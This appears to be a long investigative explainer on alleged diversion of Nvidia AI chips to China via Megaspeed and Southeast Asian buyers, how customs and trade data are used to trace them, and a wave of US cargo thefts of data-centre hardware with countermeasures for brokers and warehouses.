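The evidence against Lui includes an email stating that his servers had gone on to China. No evidence that direct has become public about Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. US officials have investigated it since 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China. They have announced no charges, and Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Most public information about its purchases comes from customs records that journalists obtained through commercial databases. These records are good evidence of what entered Malaysia and Indonesia, but not of where the chips are now.

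### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company whose owners include China's central government. 7Road split it off in 2023, and that November a company with a Singaporean owner bought it, according to SBS's *엔비디아칩 중국 밀반입*, a Korean summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If it had remained a Chinese company's subsidiary, Megaspeed would have needed a US licence for these chips wherever it took delivery. Nvidia looked into the ownership and concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

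*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (The New York Times, 2025) traced more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology that were sent to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, between June 2024 and June 2025. The shipments were worth nearly $2 billion. Most came from Aivres, a California company that the corporate database WireScreen identifies as a subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023, but Aivres could still buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is an American company.

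Bloomberg found a much larger total. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises the investigation, reports that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025. The Times had used the database ImportGenius to count one subsidiary's imports into Malaysia. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian records from another firm, Big Trade Data, and covered five more months. One delivery in November 2025 accounts for $787 million of the difference. Without it, Bloomberg's total is still about $3.8 billion, nearly twice the Times' figure, so an investigator who searches one country's records for one company name can miss about half of what a buyer imported.

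### Reading a customs record

The Times printed one of the Speedmatrix records. Its main entries were:

| Field | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 June 2024 | Fixes when the servers should have reached Malaysia |
| Exporter | Aivres Systems, San Jose, California | Leads to the seller's parent company |
| Importer | Speedmatrix, Klang, Malaysia | Gives an address to visit |
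| Tariff code | 8471809000 | Very little |
| Product | A Kaytus server model with H800 chips | Identifies the chip |
| Value | $25,416,423 | Allows a rough count of the servers |
| Route | Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, by air | Covers this flight only |

The first six digits of a tariff code are the same worldwide, and each country adds its own digits after them. Here the six digits are 8471.80, which covers computer units that fit nowhere else under heading 8471. Because the code also covers ordinary equipment, reporters search the product descriptions for model names such as "H800". This works only if the exporter described the goods honestly, so it would not have found the H200 boards that went through New Jersey as "Sandkyan" adapters.

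The printed entries do not include the number of servers. At the $282,000 that Lui paid for each H100 server, $25.4 million would buy about 90 servers, or 720 chips, though the H800 models may have had a different price. Bloomberg's totals can be tested in the same way:

$4.6 billion ÷ 136,000 = about $33,800 per chip

That comes to roughly $271,000 for an eight-chip server, close to Lui's price, so the chip count and the dollar figure are at least consistent with each other.

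Database companies collect such records from countries that release them, standardize the company names and sell access. The United States releases cargo lists for arriving and departing ships but not for aircraft, which carry most AI servers. The Times could see this shipment because it had the Malaysian import records. Many governments, including Singapore's, keep company-level records confidential.

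### What visitors found

A Times reporter went to the address on the record and found a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign on it and nobody inside. Speedmatrix had another office on the upper floors of a shopping mall in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where an administrator said it was "not clear" what the company did. At Megaspeed's headquarters in Singapore, the reporters found two employees, one of whom said most of the clients were Chinese. All this is odd for a company spending billions, although a cloud company keeps its servers in data centres and needs few office staff.

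A BIS official had made a more important visit in September 2024, to a data centre in Sedenak Tech Park in Johor, where Nvidia hardware belonging to Megaspeed was still in its boxes. Some companies keep goods boxed so that they can show them to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere, but new servers also sit in boxes while a data centre is under construction. Three people familiar with the inspection told the Times that US officials suspected some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

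After the visit, the officials told Nvidia and the Singaporean and Malaysian governments about their concerns. Megaspeed made most of its purchases after that. As in the Keelung case, the sellers could have held back each delivery until the servers from the previous one were running.

### Setting imports against servers

To reconcile a company's imports with the servers it holds, an investigator collects every name under which the company imports, removes duplicate records, and converts the product descriptions into a number of chips. The rest is subtraction:

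unexplained = imported − lawfully sent abroad − installed − in storage

For Megaspeed, Bloomberg could fill in only part of this. More than half of the 136,000 chips, so at least 68,000, belonged to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300 and that the United States does not allow into China. About 17,500 of those arrived in November 2025, perhaps too late for anyone to have installed them. That leaves some 50,000 Blackwell chips from earlier deliveries. When Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres, they saw only a few thousand. Taking "a few thousand" as 5,000:

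50,000 − 5,000 = 45,000

These 45,000 chips had to be in storage, at sites Nvidia had not visited, or somewhere Megaspeed had not declared. Running them in eight-chip servers would take nearly 80 megawatts, excluding cooling. They were worth about $1.5 billion at Bloomberg's average price.

Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require permits for Southeast Asia. A large stockpile could therefore be innocent, since a company that expected to lose access to chips might well have bought more than it could install. A smuggler would also have hurried to beat the deadline, so the timing fits both explanations, but counting the chips in the warehouses would show which is right.

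Nvidia says it inspected warehouses. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its visits had confirmed the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. It declined to say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing from the data centres.

Bloomberg later found that the figure Nvidia gave US officials for its partners' chip sales to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). An inspector relying on that figure could find every chip it covered and never look for the other 50,000. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on their statements. Bloomberg had found no evidence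 that Megaspeed passed chips to China, according to SBS's summary.

### Contracts are not deliveries

Reuters has since examined 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, in which Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware. They include a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for another 440, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, a copy of the Reuters story. The deposit and the order both involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

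Each of those systems works out at about $3.45 million, far too much for an ordinary eight-chip server. The customs records help to explain it. The November 2025 delivery cost about $44,900 per chip, and Nvidia sells those chips in racks of 72:

$44,900 × 72 = $3.2 million

The "systems" were therefore probably whole racks, and 615 of them would contain about 44,000 chips.

The gap between the $13.3 billion of contracts and the $4.6 billion of imports does not measure missing hardware, because companies amend and cancel orders, and the approvals also covered loans, customer deposits and data centre agreements. The documents do not show hardware reaching China or who used the computing power.

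### The sales ban and the delivery that followed it

The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a joint timeline of the inquiry that the Commerce and Justice departments published on 16 November 2026. Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. That month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the investigation.

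Nvidia says it stopped sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts that Commerce has since allowed. Yet Malaysian trade records for November 2025 list at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips for Megaspeed, in the $787 million delivery. They would fill about 244 racks, each weighing over 1,500 kilograms.

The ban and the delivery could both have happened. Nvidia sells mostly to server makers, which may have had chips in stock or filled an earlier order. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, asking whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. If it named only the parent company, a server maker could have checked Speedmatrix's name against the ban, found no match and made the sale.

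Nvidia's public statements at the time made the ban hard to recognise. In October 2025 the company told the Times that Megaspeed had not placed new orders for months, but did not explain why. In November it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and was told no. Nvidia may have asked before June, in which case the two statements are consistent. But a no-sell list protects against diversion only if every server maker and distributor has it, and they have no reason to check a company that still seems to be a customer in good standing. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026, according to Stanciuc.

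### The Entity List entry

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 amid reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, to whom he is not related. He returned 11 days later, and by then the scandal had drawn public attention to Commerce's handling of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those who complained that Commerce had not blacklisted the company, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*.

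BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November. The six include Megaspeed's parent Swiftdata, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, and Speedmatrix. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply any of the seven. It cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced computing products, which is a lower standard than proof that they had. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex a mistake and plans to challenge it, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

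McGuire also questioned whether the listing reaches chips made outside the United States, because BIS left out a footnote that it normally uses to extend a listing to such goods. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, a BIS spokesperson answered that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. The direct product rule already covers AI chips worldwide, so BIS is probably right about them.

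Naming the subsidiaries closes the gap that McGuire saw in Nvidia's ban, but it does nothing about chips that Megaspeed already has. Megaspeed said on 12 November that a US law firm would make a full inventory of its chips, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. A list of each chip's serial number and location would settle much of the dispute if someone independent then visited the sites and tested a random sample.

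### A serial number in Shanghai

Bloomberg found stronger evidence of Nvidia hardware in China in loan records. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, its report in The Straits Times, describes a Shanghai company that borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14 million, against equipment in a local data centre. The lender's filings gave one item's serial number. Reporters entered it in a public warranty database, which listed the maker as Gigabyte of Taiwan and the model as a GB300 rack with 72 chips. A second company had borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025, using papers that described a server with GB200 chips at the same site.

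The serial number ties the rack to one site, which a customs record almost never does. The number comes from a loan document, and a borrower could have copied it from a rack elsewhere, but lenders have their own reason to check that the collateral exists.

Bloomberg reports that the site has ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed, but it could not establish how the rack got there. Gigabyte would not tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack or when. Gigabyte's records are the missing evidence, and US investigators, unlike journalists, can demand them. If those records and the Malaysian imports could both be traced to Speedmatrix, that would be the first public evidence that a machine Megaspeed had imported was in China.

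### The Singapore fraud case

In late February 2025, Singapore's police and customs officers raided more than 20 locations (Lim 2025, *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling*). They arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three of them, Aaron Woon, Alan Wei and Li Ming, with fraud, alleging deception about where servers made by Dell and Super Micro would end up. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* puts the total at more than $390 million. As in Keelung, the prosecutors used an ordinary local offence, because breaking US export rules is not itself a crime in Singapore.

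The servers had gone to Malaysia, and Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the question was whether they had stayed there or "went to somewhere else". His government asked Malaysia and the United States for help, according to Fortune (2025), because only Malaysia could tell whether the servers had left again. Megaspeed is not among the accused. It is unclear how far the case has moved since the first hearings in March 2025.

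Malaysia had little control over that second journey at the time. That March its trade minister said Washington wanted the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship", Fortune (2025) reported. In July Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transfer the chips. The permits create export records that an investigator can compare with the import records. A smuggler can still ship chips without a permit, but doing so now also breaks Malaysian law.

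Cooperation has also been a problem in the Megaspeed inquiry. RedState cites two people familiar with the case who said that Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while it sought American help to trace servers, but that it received little help.

### Mirror statistics

Even where shipment records are secret, governments publish monthly trade totals by tariff code and partner country. A lawful export should appear in the statistics of both the exporting and the importing country. Economists call comparing the two "mirror statistics".

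Suppose one country reports exporting $500 million of servers to its neighbour in a quarter, and the neighbour reports importing $380 million from it. The $120 million gap might be smuggling, but an analyst has to rule out several other explanations first.

Freight is the easiest explanation for the gap to rule out. Most countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports, so the import figure should be slightly higher, but here it is lower. Freight also adds little to the value of an AI server. At an assumed $10 a kilogram, flying a 130-kilogram server costs $1,300, less than half a percent of a $282,000 price.

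Timing can explain more of the gap, because servers that leave on the last day of a quarter may arrive in the next one. The analyst should therefore compare whole years or shift one series by a month. The two customs services may also have used different codes for the same machine, in which case a shortfall under one code will have a matching surplus under another.

Re-exports cause the hardest problem. Exporting countries usually report where goods are going next, while importing countries usually report where they were made. If a trader in Malaysia sells a Taiwanese server to a customer in Thailand, Malaysia records an export to Thailand and Thailand records an import from Taiwan. The Malaysian and Thai figures disagree even though both countries reported honestly. Adding up all of Thailand's imports under the code, whatever their origin, removes this error.

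Any remaining discrepancy is a reason to look at individual companies, but only large diversions will be visible this way. Prosecutors valued the 74 servers in the Keelung case at about $23 million. *The Data Center Empire in Malaysia* (2026), a newsletter by a pseudonymous analyst, puts Singapore's imports of Nvidia chips in April 2026 at more than $2 billion. The servers would be about 1% of that, well within the ordinary disagreement between two countries' figures.

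The method also fails if a smuggler makes the same false declaration in both countries. If they declare a server as an ordinary computer in both, for example, the two countries' statistics will match.

### Billed to Singapore, shipped elsewhere

Nvidia's sales invoiced to Singapore rose from $2.3 billion in its 2023 financial year to $23.7 billion in 2025. The chips did not necessarily go there, because a multinational company may buy and pay through an office in Singapore but take delivery in the United States, Taiwan or Malaysia. Shilov (2025), in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*, notes that many observers took the rise as a sign of smuggling to China.

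Nvidia's annual report for 2025 explained that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing, and put shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of its revenue. Its revenue that year was $130.5 billion:

130.5 × 0.02 = $2.6 billion

At least $21 billion of the $23.7 billion therefore went somewhere else. Some of that may have reached China unlawfully, but the Singapore total does not show how much. An investigator would need the delivery address for each invoice, which Nvidia has but does not publish.

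The 2026 figures suggest that far more hardware now physically enters Singapore. According to the same newsletter, most of it continues by road to data centres in Johor, so Singapore and Malaysia may each record the same chips as an import. Adding the two countries' totals without subtracting that cross-border trade would count those chips twice.

### Free zones and rented chips

Free zones are areas, often beside ports and airports, where companies can store and repack goods without formally importing them. Some countries leave goods in these zones out of their import statistics until they enter the domestic market. A company can fly a server into such a zone, repack it and fly it out again without the server appearing in those statistics. The carrier and the warehouse still have records of it, so investigators have to get the evidence from them.

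Customs records don't show who uses chips over the internet. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* describes a *Financial Times* report on a data centre near Osaka. A Japanese company, Datasection, owns the Blackwell chips there, and China's Tencent reportedly uses them under a contract worth more than $1 billion. An inspector would find every server at the address on the import papers, with the right serial number.

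Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed rented capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites. Such rentals were generally lawful until BIS restricted them in November 2026. But US officials were also asking whether Megaspeed was in practice a Chinese company, which would have made its chip purchases unlawful. Finding all 136,000 chips would clear Megaspeed of shipping them to China but would not settle the question of its ownership.

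### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the chips that smugglers have taken into China. The best-known estimate, published in 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Times cites experts who believe the total may be in the hundreds of thousands. By November 2026, US officials believed the trade was worth billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, a billion dollars would buy about 27,000 chips.

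Estimates like these have to combine known cases with a guess about how many go undetected. If the allegations are true, the known cases give a rough minimum. The table uses the same $300,000 price for cases where prosecutors gave only a value.

| Case | Allegedly reached China | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Company-1, Super Micro case | At least $510 million of servers | 13,600 |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers | 8,000 |
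| Operation Gatekeeper | About $50 million of chips | 1,300 |
| Keelung | 74 servers | 592 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 chips | 400 |

The total of about 24,000 chips excludes Megaspeed's chips and the Singapore servers, because nobody has shown where they went. If everything Company-1 bought reached China, its share would rise to about 67,000 and the total to about 77,000.

These cases run from 2023 to 2026, and more than half of the 24,000 chips were shipped in 2025 or later. The cases therefore account for only a small part of the 140,000 chips estimated for 2024. Either most smuggling that year went undetected or the median estimate is too high, and these cases are not enough to determine which. Investigators find large, careless schemes more easily than small, careful ones, so multiplying the known total by a fixed factor would not give a reliable estimate of all smuggling.

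A top-down count would start from the chips Nvidia made and subtract those in known data centres outside China. Its error would probably be larger than the number being estimated. If Nvidia sold 3 million chips in a year and analysts could locate them to within 5%, the uncertainty would be 150,000 chips, more than the median estimate.

The 2024 figure also can't be applied to 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Approval did not guarantee delivery, but buyers who could get an H200 legally had less reason to buy one from a smuggler. They still had no legal way to import a Blackwell chip.

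## Truckloads of AI hardware stolen in the United States

The smuggling cases described so far began with a purchase, but thieves also steal AI hardware from American warehouses and trucks. They have stolen more than $100 million of data centre equipment in transit since June 2026, according to an NBC News investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. The police have said little about the largest thefts, so most of the detail comes from private investigators and companies that track cargo crime.

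| Load | Reported value | What officials have confirmed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland to Fort Worth, August 2026 | $11.4 million | A grand theft, reported on 13 September | No |
| Load for Georgia, summer 2026 | $13 million | Nothing reported | No |
| Load for Texas, summer 2026 | $10 million | Nothing reported | No |
| Reno, 2026 | $38 million | Nothing reported | Not known |
| Racks and memory, by March 2026 | $31 million | An investigation in Utah | Empty trailer only |
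| Reno, July 2025 | $15 million | Theft of a loaded trailer | Empty trailer only |
| Burlingame warehouse, December 2024 | $7 million | Federal charges against six people | Not known |

### Six pallets from Oakland

On 29 August 2026 a truck with a food transport company's logo arrived in Oakland, California, for a scheduled pickup and left with six pallets of Nvidia hardware bound for Fort Worth, Texas. It headed south and stopped several times for hours. Investigators later traced it to San Bernardino County, east of Los Angeles, where they lost its trail. The theft became public on 4 November, when the East Bay Times reported it, according to Infobae's *Un camión con USD 11,4 millones en equipos de Nvidia desapareció* (2026).

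Oakland police confirm only that they are investigating a grand theft reported on 13 September and have made no arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$11.4 million in Nvidia cargo reportedly stolen in Oakland heist* (2026). KTVU's *$11.4M Oakland-based Nvidia shipment stolen en route to Texas* cites court records for the description and value of the cargo. RedState's *$11.4 Million in Nvidia Hardware Is Missing* (2026) adds that police have not named the owner, carrier or driver, or said whether anyone impersonated a trucking company.

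Nobody has said publicly what was on the pallets. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* calls the goods GPUs, the type of processor used for AI, but the police have not confirmed that. The article also quotes Olaf Groth, a business professor at Berkeley, as putting the American price of a chip at about $550,000, roughly the price of a whole B300 server. At that price, $11.4 million would buy about 20 servers, or more than three per pallet. A server of this size usually takes up most of a pallet, so the load may have consisted of circuit boards or other parts.

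The police did not hear about the theft until 13 September, by which time the thieves had had two weeks to unload the truck and sell or ship the contents. Oakland is about 1,700 miles from Fort Worth, three or four days' drive for one person, so the truck should have arrived around 2 September. The buyers noticed early that month that it had not arrived.

### The two loads whose escorts were struck

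The loads for Georgia and Texas both had escorts. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*, which draws on the NBC report, says off-duty police officers were helping to guard the Georgia load when a car hit their vehicle. They had to stop, and the truck drove on. Another car hit the Texas load's escort, and that truck disappeared too.

WIRED had described two such attacks in August. In one, a driver rear-ended the escort and fled. In the other, a car nudged the escort into a spin, a manoeuvre that police use to end chases. Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026) quotes WIRED as saying that the escorts drove unmarked vehicles, so the attackers must have learned some other way which cars to hit.

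The two thefts WIRED reported are probably the same two, although WIRED said the trucks were travelling from Silicon Valley to Southern California, not to Georgia and Texas. Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who now investigates cargo crime privately, described the attacks to both news organisations, and trucks going from Silicon Valley to Georgia or Texas commonly pass through Southern California.

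Tom's Hardware reported that five state and local police agencies could not confirm the attacks to WIRED. Two other freight security specialists backed up Pachuca's account, although they may have heard about the thefts through the same industry contacts. Neither truck has been found.

IBTimes UK's figures for the Georgia load are hard to reconcile with a shipment of complete servers. It reported that the trailer held "hundreds of pounds" of server equipment, or less than 450 kilograms, worth $13 million. That is at least $29,000 a kilogram, while a B300 server that costs $550,000 and weighs at least 130 kilograms is worth no more than about $4,200 a kilogram. Either the trailer was carrying loose processors, memory or similar parts, or one of the two reported figures is wrong.

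### Reno and the $31 million load

The $38 million theft in Reno, Nevada, is the largest reported loss and the hardest to assess, because the Tom's Hardware summary of the NBC report gives only the city, the year and the amount.

A slightly smaller theft is better documented. *How cargo thieves are stealing millions*, a March 2026 Washington Post report by Frankel, describes how someone posing as a driver took a trailer carrying 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules. An industry notice gave the cargo's value as $31 million. Days later the trailer turned up empty in Irwindale, near Los Angeles. The Utah Attorney General's Office is investigating.

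Those racks cannot have been full of Nvidia's best chips. Forty complete racks at 1,500 kilograms each would weigh 60 tonnes, about three times what an American truck can normally carry, and they would cost more than $100 million. They may have been little more than metal frames. If they were worth nothing at all, the memory modules would account for the whole sum at:

$31,000,000 ÷ 108,230 = $286 each

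That is a believable price for server memory, so the largest documented theft of "AI hardware" may not have included a single AI chip.

The earlier Reno theft took much less planning. According to FreightWaves' *Semi-trailer with $15M in Apple products, semiconductors stolen in Nevada*, thieves drove a tractor onto a trucking company's lot on 3 July 2025, hitched up a loaded trailer and left. The police confirmed the theft but said the total loss was unknown. An unnamed source valued the load at $15 million and said it included AMD chips. The source also said that the lot had no fence or guards and that the load had arrived after everyone had gone home. The trailer was later found empty in Madera, California.

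The Burlingame case is the only one of the seven known to have led to criminal charges. Thieves took $7.04 million of Nvidia chips from a warehouse there the day before Super Micro was due to receive them, according to Briefly's *As Bay Area tech companies rake in billions*. The timing suggests that the thieves knew the delivery schedule. Federal prosecutors have charged six people from Southern California, whom the authorities link to $22 million of thefts over five years. SFist's *Alleged SoCal Tech Burglar Crew Charged With Stealing $22 Million* (2025) reports that a 2022 search of the alleged leaders' home turned up radio signal jammers, which can block a tracker's signal.

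In September 2026 someone stole two trailers, at least one with Nvidia's branding, from a warehouse in Fremont, near Oakland, apparently without knowing that they contained sand. A company was using the sand, about 18 tonnes of it, as a dummy load for tests. The police found both trailers in the next town. Nobody has connected this theft to the one in Oakland.

Police have recovered some smaller loads. In the summer of 2026 they found $550,000 worth of network switches destined for Meta. In May, Southern California authorities said they had seized $4 million worth of allegedly stolen cargo, including data centre cooling equipment, and arrested one person, according to TechSpot.

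### How thieves get the load handed to them

Thieves often don't need to break into a warehouse. A company with goods to ship usually hires a freight broker, who advertises the job on a load board, an online marketplace where trucking companies bid for work. The broker, who has often never met the winning company, checks its federal registration number, insurance and reputation, then tells the warehouse to expect a truck.

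The FBI's public advisory *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (30 April 2026) explains how thieves abuse this system. They send a broker or carrier a fake email, for example about a bad review, with a link that installs remote-access software. They can then read the company's messages and act in its name. Some thieves also post fake jobs on load boards to infect the computers of carriers that respond.

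Next they bid for a real load while posing as a carrier with a good record. They may change that carrier's contact details in the federal register, so that a broker who calls to check reaches the thieves. The real carrier may know nothing until brokers ask it about missing cargo. The thieves then hire another trucker to do the job, a practice called double-brokering, and supply an altered bill of lading with a different destination. The trucker may believe the job is genuine. At the new destination, an accomplice loads the goods onto another truck. Some thieves then demand a ransom from the broker.

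Criminals can also buy a trucking company with a good record instead of impersonating one. Investigators found that the registration numbers of both carriers in the WIRED cases had recently changed hands. They also believe both drivers were involved, since each kept going after losing the escort. Escorts offer little protection against a theft that involves the driver.

The thieves also defeated the tracking of at least two loads. A tracking app was reporting the Texas load's position, and investigators concluded that someone had fed the app false coordinates. In the $31 million case, the fake driver agreed to let the broker track his phone. The signal stopped about an hour outside El Paso, nearly 800 miles from where the trailer turned up. Either the truck turned round, or the phone had been travelling without it.

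It is unclear whether thieves used any of these methods in Oakland. Infobae reports that the FBI has not classified that theft as this type of fraud.

### Fewer thefts, larger losses

The US government does not publish national figures on cargo theft, so the industry relies on figures from Verisk CargoNet, as Lockridge (2026) notes in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. CargoNet collects reports of stolen goods of every kind from the United States and Canada and estimates the losses.

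It recorded 677 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, 26% fewer than a year earlier, but estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million, according to Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026). A fall of 26% to 677 implies about 915 incidents in the second quarter of 2025, so the average loss per incident went from about $148,000 to about $450,000. The number of incidents fell to 0.74 of its earlier level while the average loss tripled:

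0.74 × 3.03 = 2.24

Total losses were therefore 2.24 times as high. A few very large thefts can cause such an increase. Tom's Hardware dates the thefts of the $13 million and $10 million loads to June. If that is right and CargoNet counted both, two of the 677 incidents made up nearly 8% of the quarter's losses.

The decline came mainly from simpler crimes. Incidents that CargoNet classifies as theft fell from 488 to 378, while fictitious pickups, in which someone collects a load under a false identity, fell only from 165 to 158. Verisk also saw fewer cases of criminals buying reputable carriers to steal freight. It says organised groups are choosing targets more carefully and favour certain goods, including metals and business computer equipment.

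The number of incidents has since fallen further. CargoNet counted 547 in the third quarter, a third fewer than a year earlier, according to Verisk. In August, Scott Cornell, who chairs the American branch of the Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), an industry group, warned that the second-quarter drop was not yet a trend, according to FreightWaves' *CargoNet reports $304.6M in losses*. Another quarter of decline makes a trend more likely, but the incident count does not show whether losses also fell.

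The dollar totals are much less certain than the counts. Verisk reported losses of $131.58 million for the first quarter of 2026, but later reported just over $121 million for the first five months. The lower figure may cover only confirmed thefts. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026) puts losses for 2025 at nearly $725 million, up 60% from 2024. Fortune (2026) cites an American Transportation Research Institute estimate of up to $6.6 billion a year, nine times as much. CargoNet records only the thefts that companies report to it, and some prefer not to report them. No published series separates AI hardware from other cargo.

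### Whether the hardware goes to China

Many investigators believe that stolen AI hardware ends up in China, and the price gap gives thieves a good reason to send it there. Pachuca and other freight investigators told WIRED that location signals from stolen components suggest many shipments go overseas. Cornell estimates that six or seven in ten stolen cargo shipments leave the country, and NBC's sources say the thieves often have foreign buyers before they take the goods.

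None of this shows that a particular load went to China, and IBTimes UK notes that the destinations of individual shipments are not public. Cornell's estimate covers all kinds of cargo. The investigators have not published the location signals, so outsiders cannot tell which parts sent them or from where. Verified Carrier, a company that vets truckers, has seen suspicious activity in India, Uzbekistan, Pakistan, Colombia and Moldova that is linked to American cargo theft, but that may show only where the people behind the fake accounts were. Groth said the Oakland hardware could be going to China or to any conflict zone.

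Much of the stolen equipment would also sell well within the United States. Memory, cables and copper are in short supply, and US controls on AI chips do not cover them. According to TechSpot, thieves in April allegedly took 34,560 optical transceiver cables and 96 network switch modules that were on the way from Mississippi to Texas. Any company building a data centre could use this equipment.

All the loads that police have recovered were still in the United States. This is weak evidence that stolen hardware stays in the country, because American police are unlikely to recover anything that has gone abroad.

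A thief who wants to sell a stolen AI server in China still needs false papers and an intermediary to export it, much like the people in Operation Gatekeeper who allegedly relabelled chips as adapters. Some stolen servers may well reach China, but the only evidence is motive and investigators' impressions.

Even if all the stolen equipment went to China, theft would be a small source of supply. The $100 million of equipment stolen since June is about a fifth of what Company-1 in the Super Micro case allegedly sent to China in roughly three weeks. An unknown share of that $100 million is cable, memory and other ordinary parts.

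### Checking the carrier and the driver

A carrier's registration number can still be valid after thieves have bought the company or changed its contact details, so it is more useful for a broker to check when the owner, telephone number or insurance last changed. If any of these changed recently, the broker should not give the carrier a multimillion-dollar load until someone has called it on an older number. This will sometimes delay an honest company that has just been sold, but the delay is minor compared with the loss of a $10 million load.

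The warehouse has the last chance to stop a false pickup. The FBI recommends confirming each pickup through a separate channel and photographing the driver, licence, number plates and truck numbers before releasing the goods. In Oakland, staff could have called the booked carrier to ask which truck and driver it had sent. If that carrier was not the food transport company whose logo was on the truck, they could have kept the pallets. The call would not have helped if thieves controlled the carrier, because they would have confirmed their own truck.

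These checks also fail if an employee of a legitimate carrier is working with the thieves. Cornell told NBC that thorough checks on drivers could prevent such crimes. Driver checks would catch false identities and past convictions, but not a driver with a clean record who has accepted a bribe. For the most valuable loads, the owner can send a second driver from a different company, so the thieves have to corrupt both.

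### Seals, trackers and security standards

A seal is a numbered bolt or cable that locks the trailer doors and has to be cut to open them. If it arrives intact with the right number, the receiver can be fairly sure that nobody opened the doors on the way. This helps to detect a thief who takes a few boxes and lets the truck continue, but it doesn't stop someone from taking the whole trailer and cutting the seal later.

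Trackers are more useful if they are independent of the driver. The fake driver in the $31 million case could agree to phone tracking because the phone was his. It is better to hide several battery-powered trackers inside the pallets and compare their satellite positions with the locations of the mobile phone masts they connect to. Someone who falsifies the satellite signal then has to defeat the mast check too. A jammer can block both signals, but their sudden loss should set off an alarm.

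Trackers have helped solve other thefts. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that trackers in one stolen rail shipment led to 11 arrests and the recovery of some of the goods. But the Long Beach Post's *Thieves stole hundreds of thousands of Nikes, Crocs and tools* reports that, according to prosecutors, members of a gang that robbed trains in Southern California knew to check shipments for hidden trackers. A tracker built into a server's case would be harder to find than one taped inside a box.

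Someone also has to watch the signal and respond. Shippers of valuable goods often forbid drivers to stop in about the first 200 miles, when thieves are most likely to be following. Under such a rule, the Oakland shipment's first long stop could have triggered a call to the police on 29 August. An alarm that reacted only to a wrong turn might have given no warning before the truck vanished, because San Bernardino County is on a normal route to Texas.

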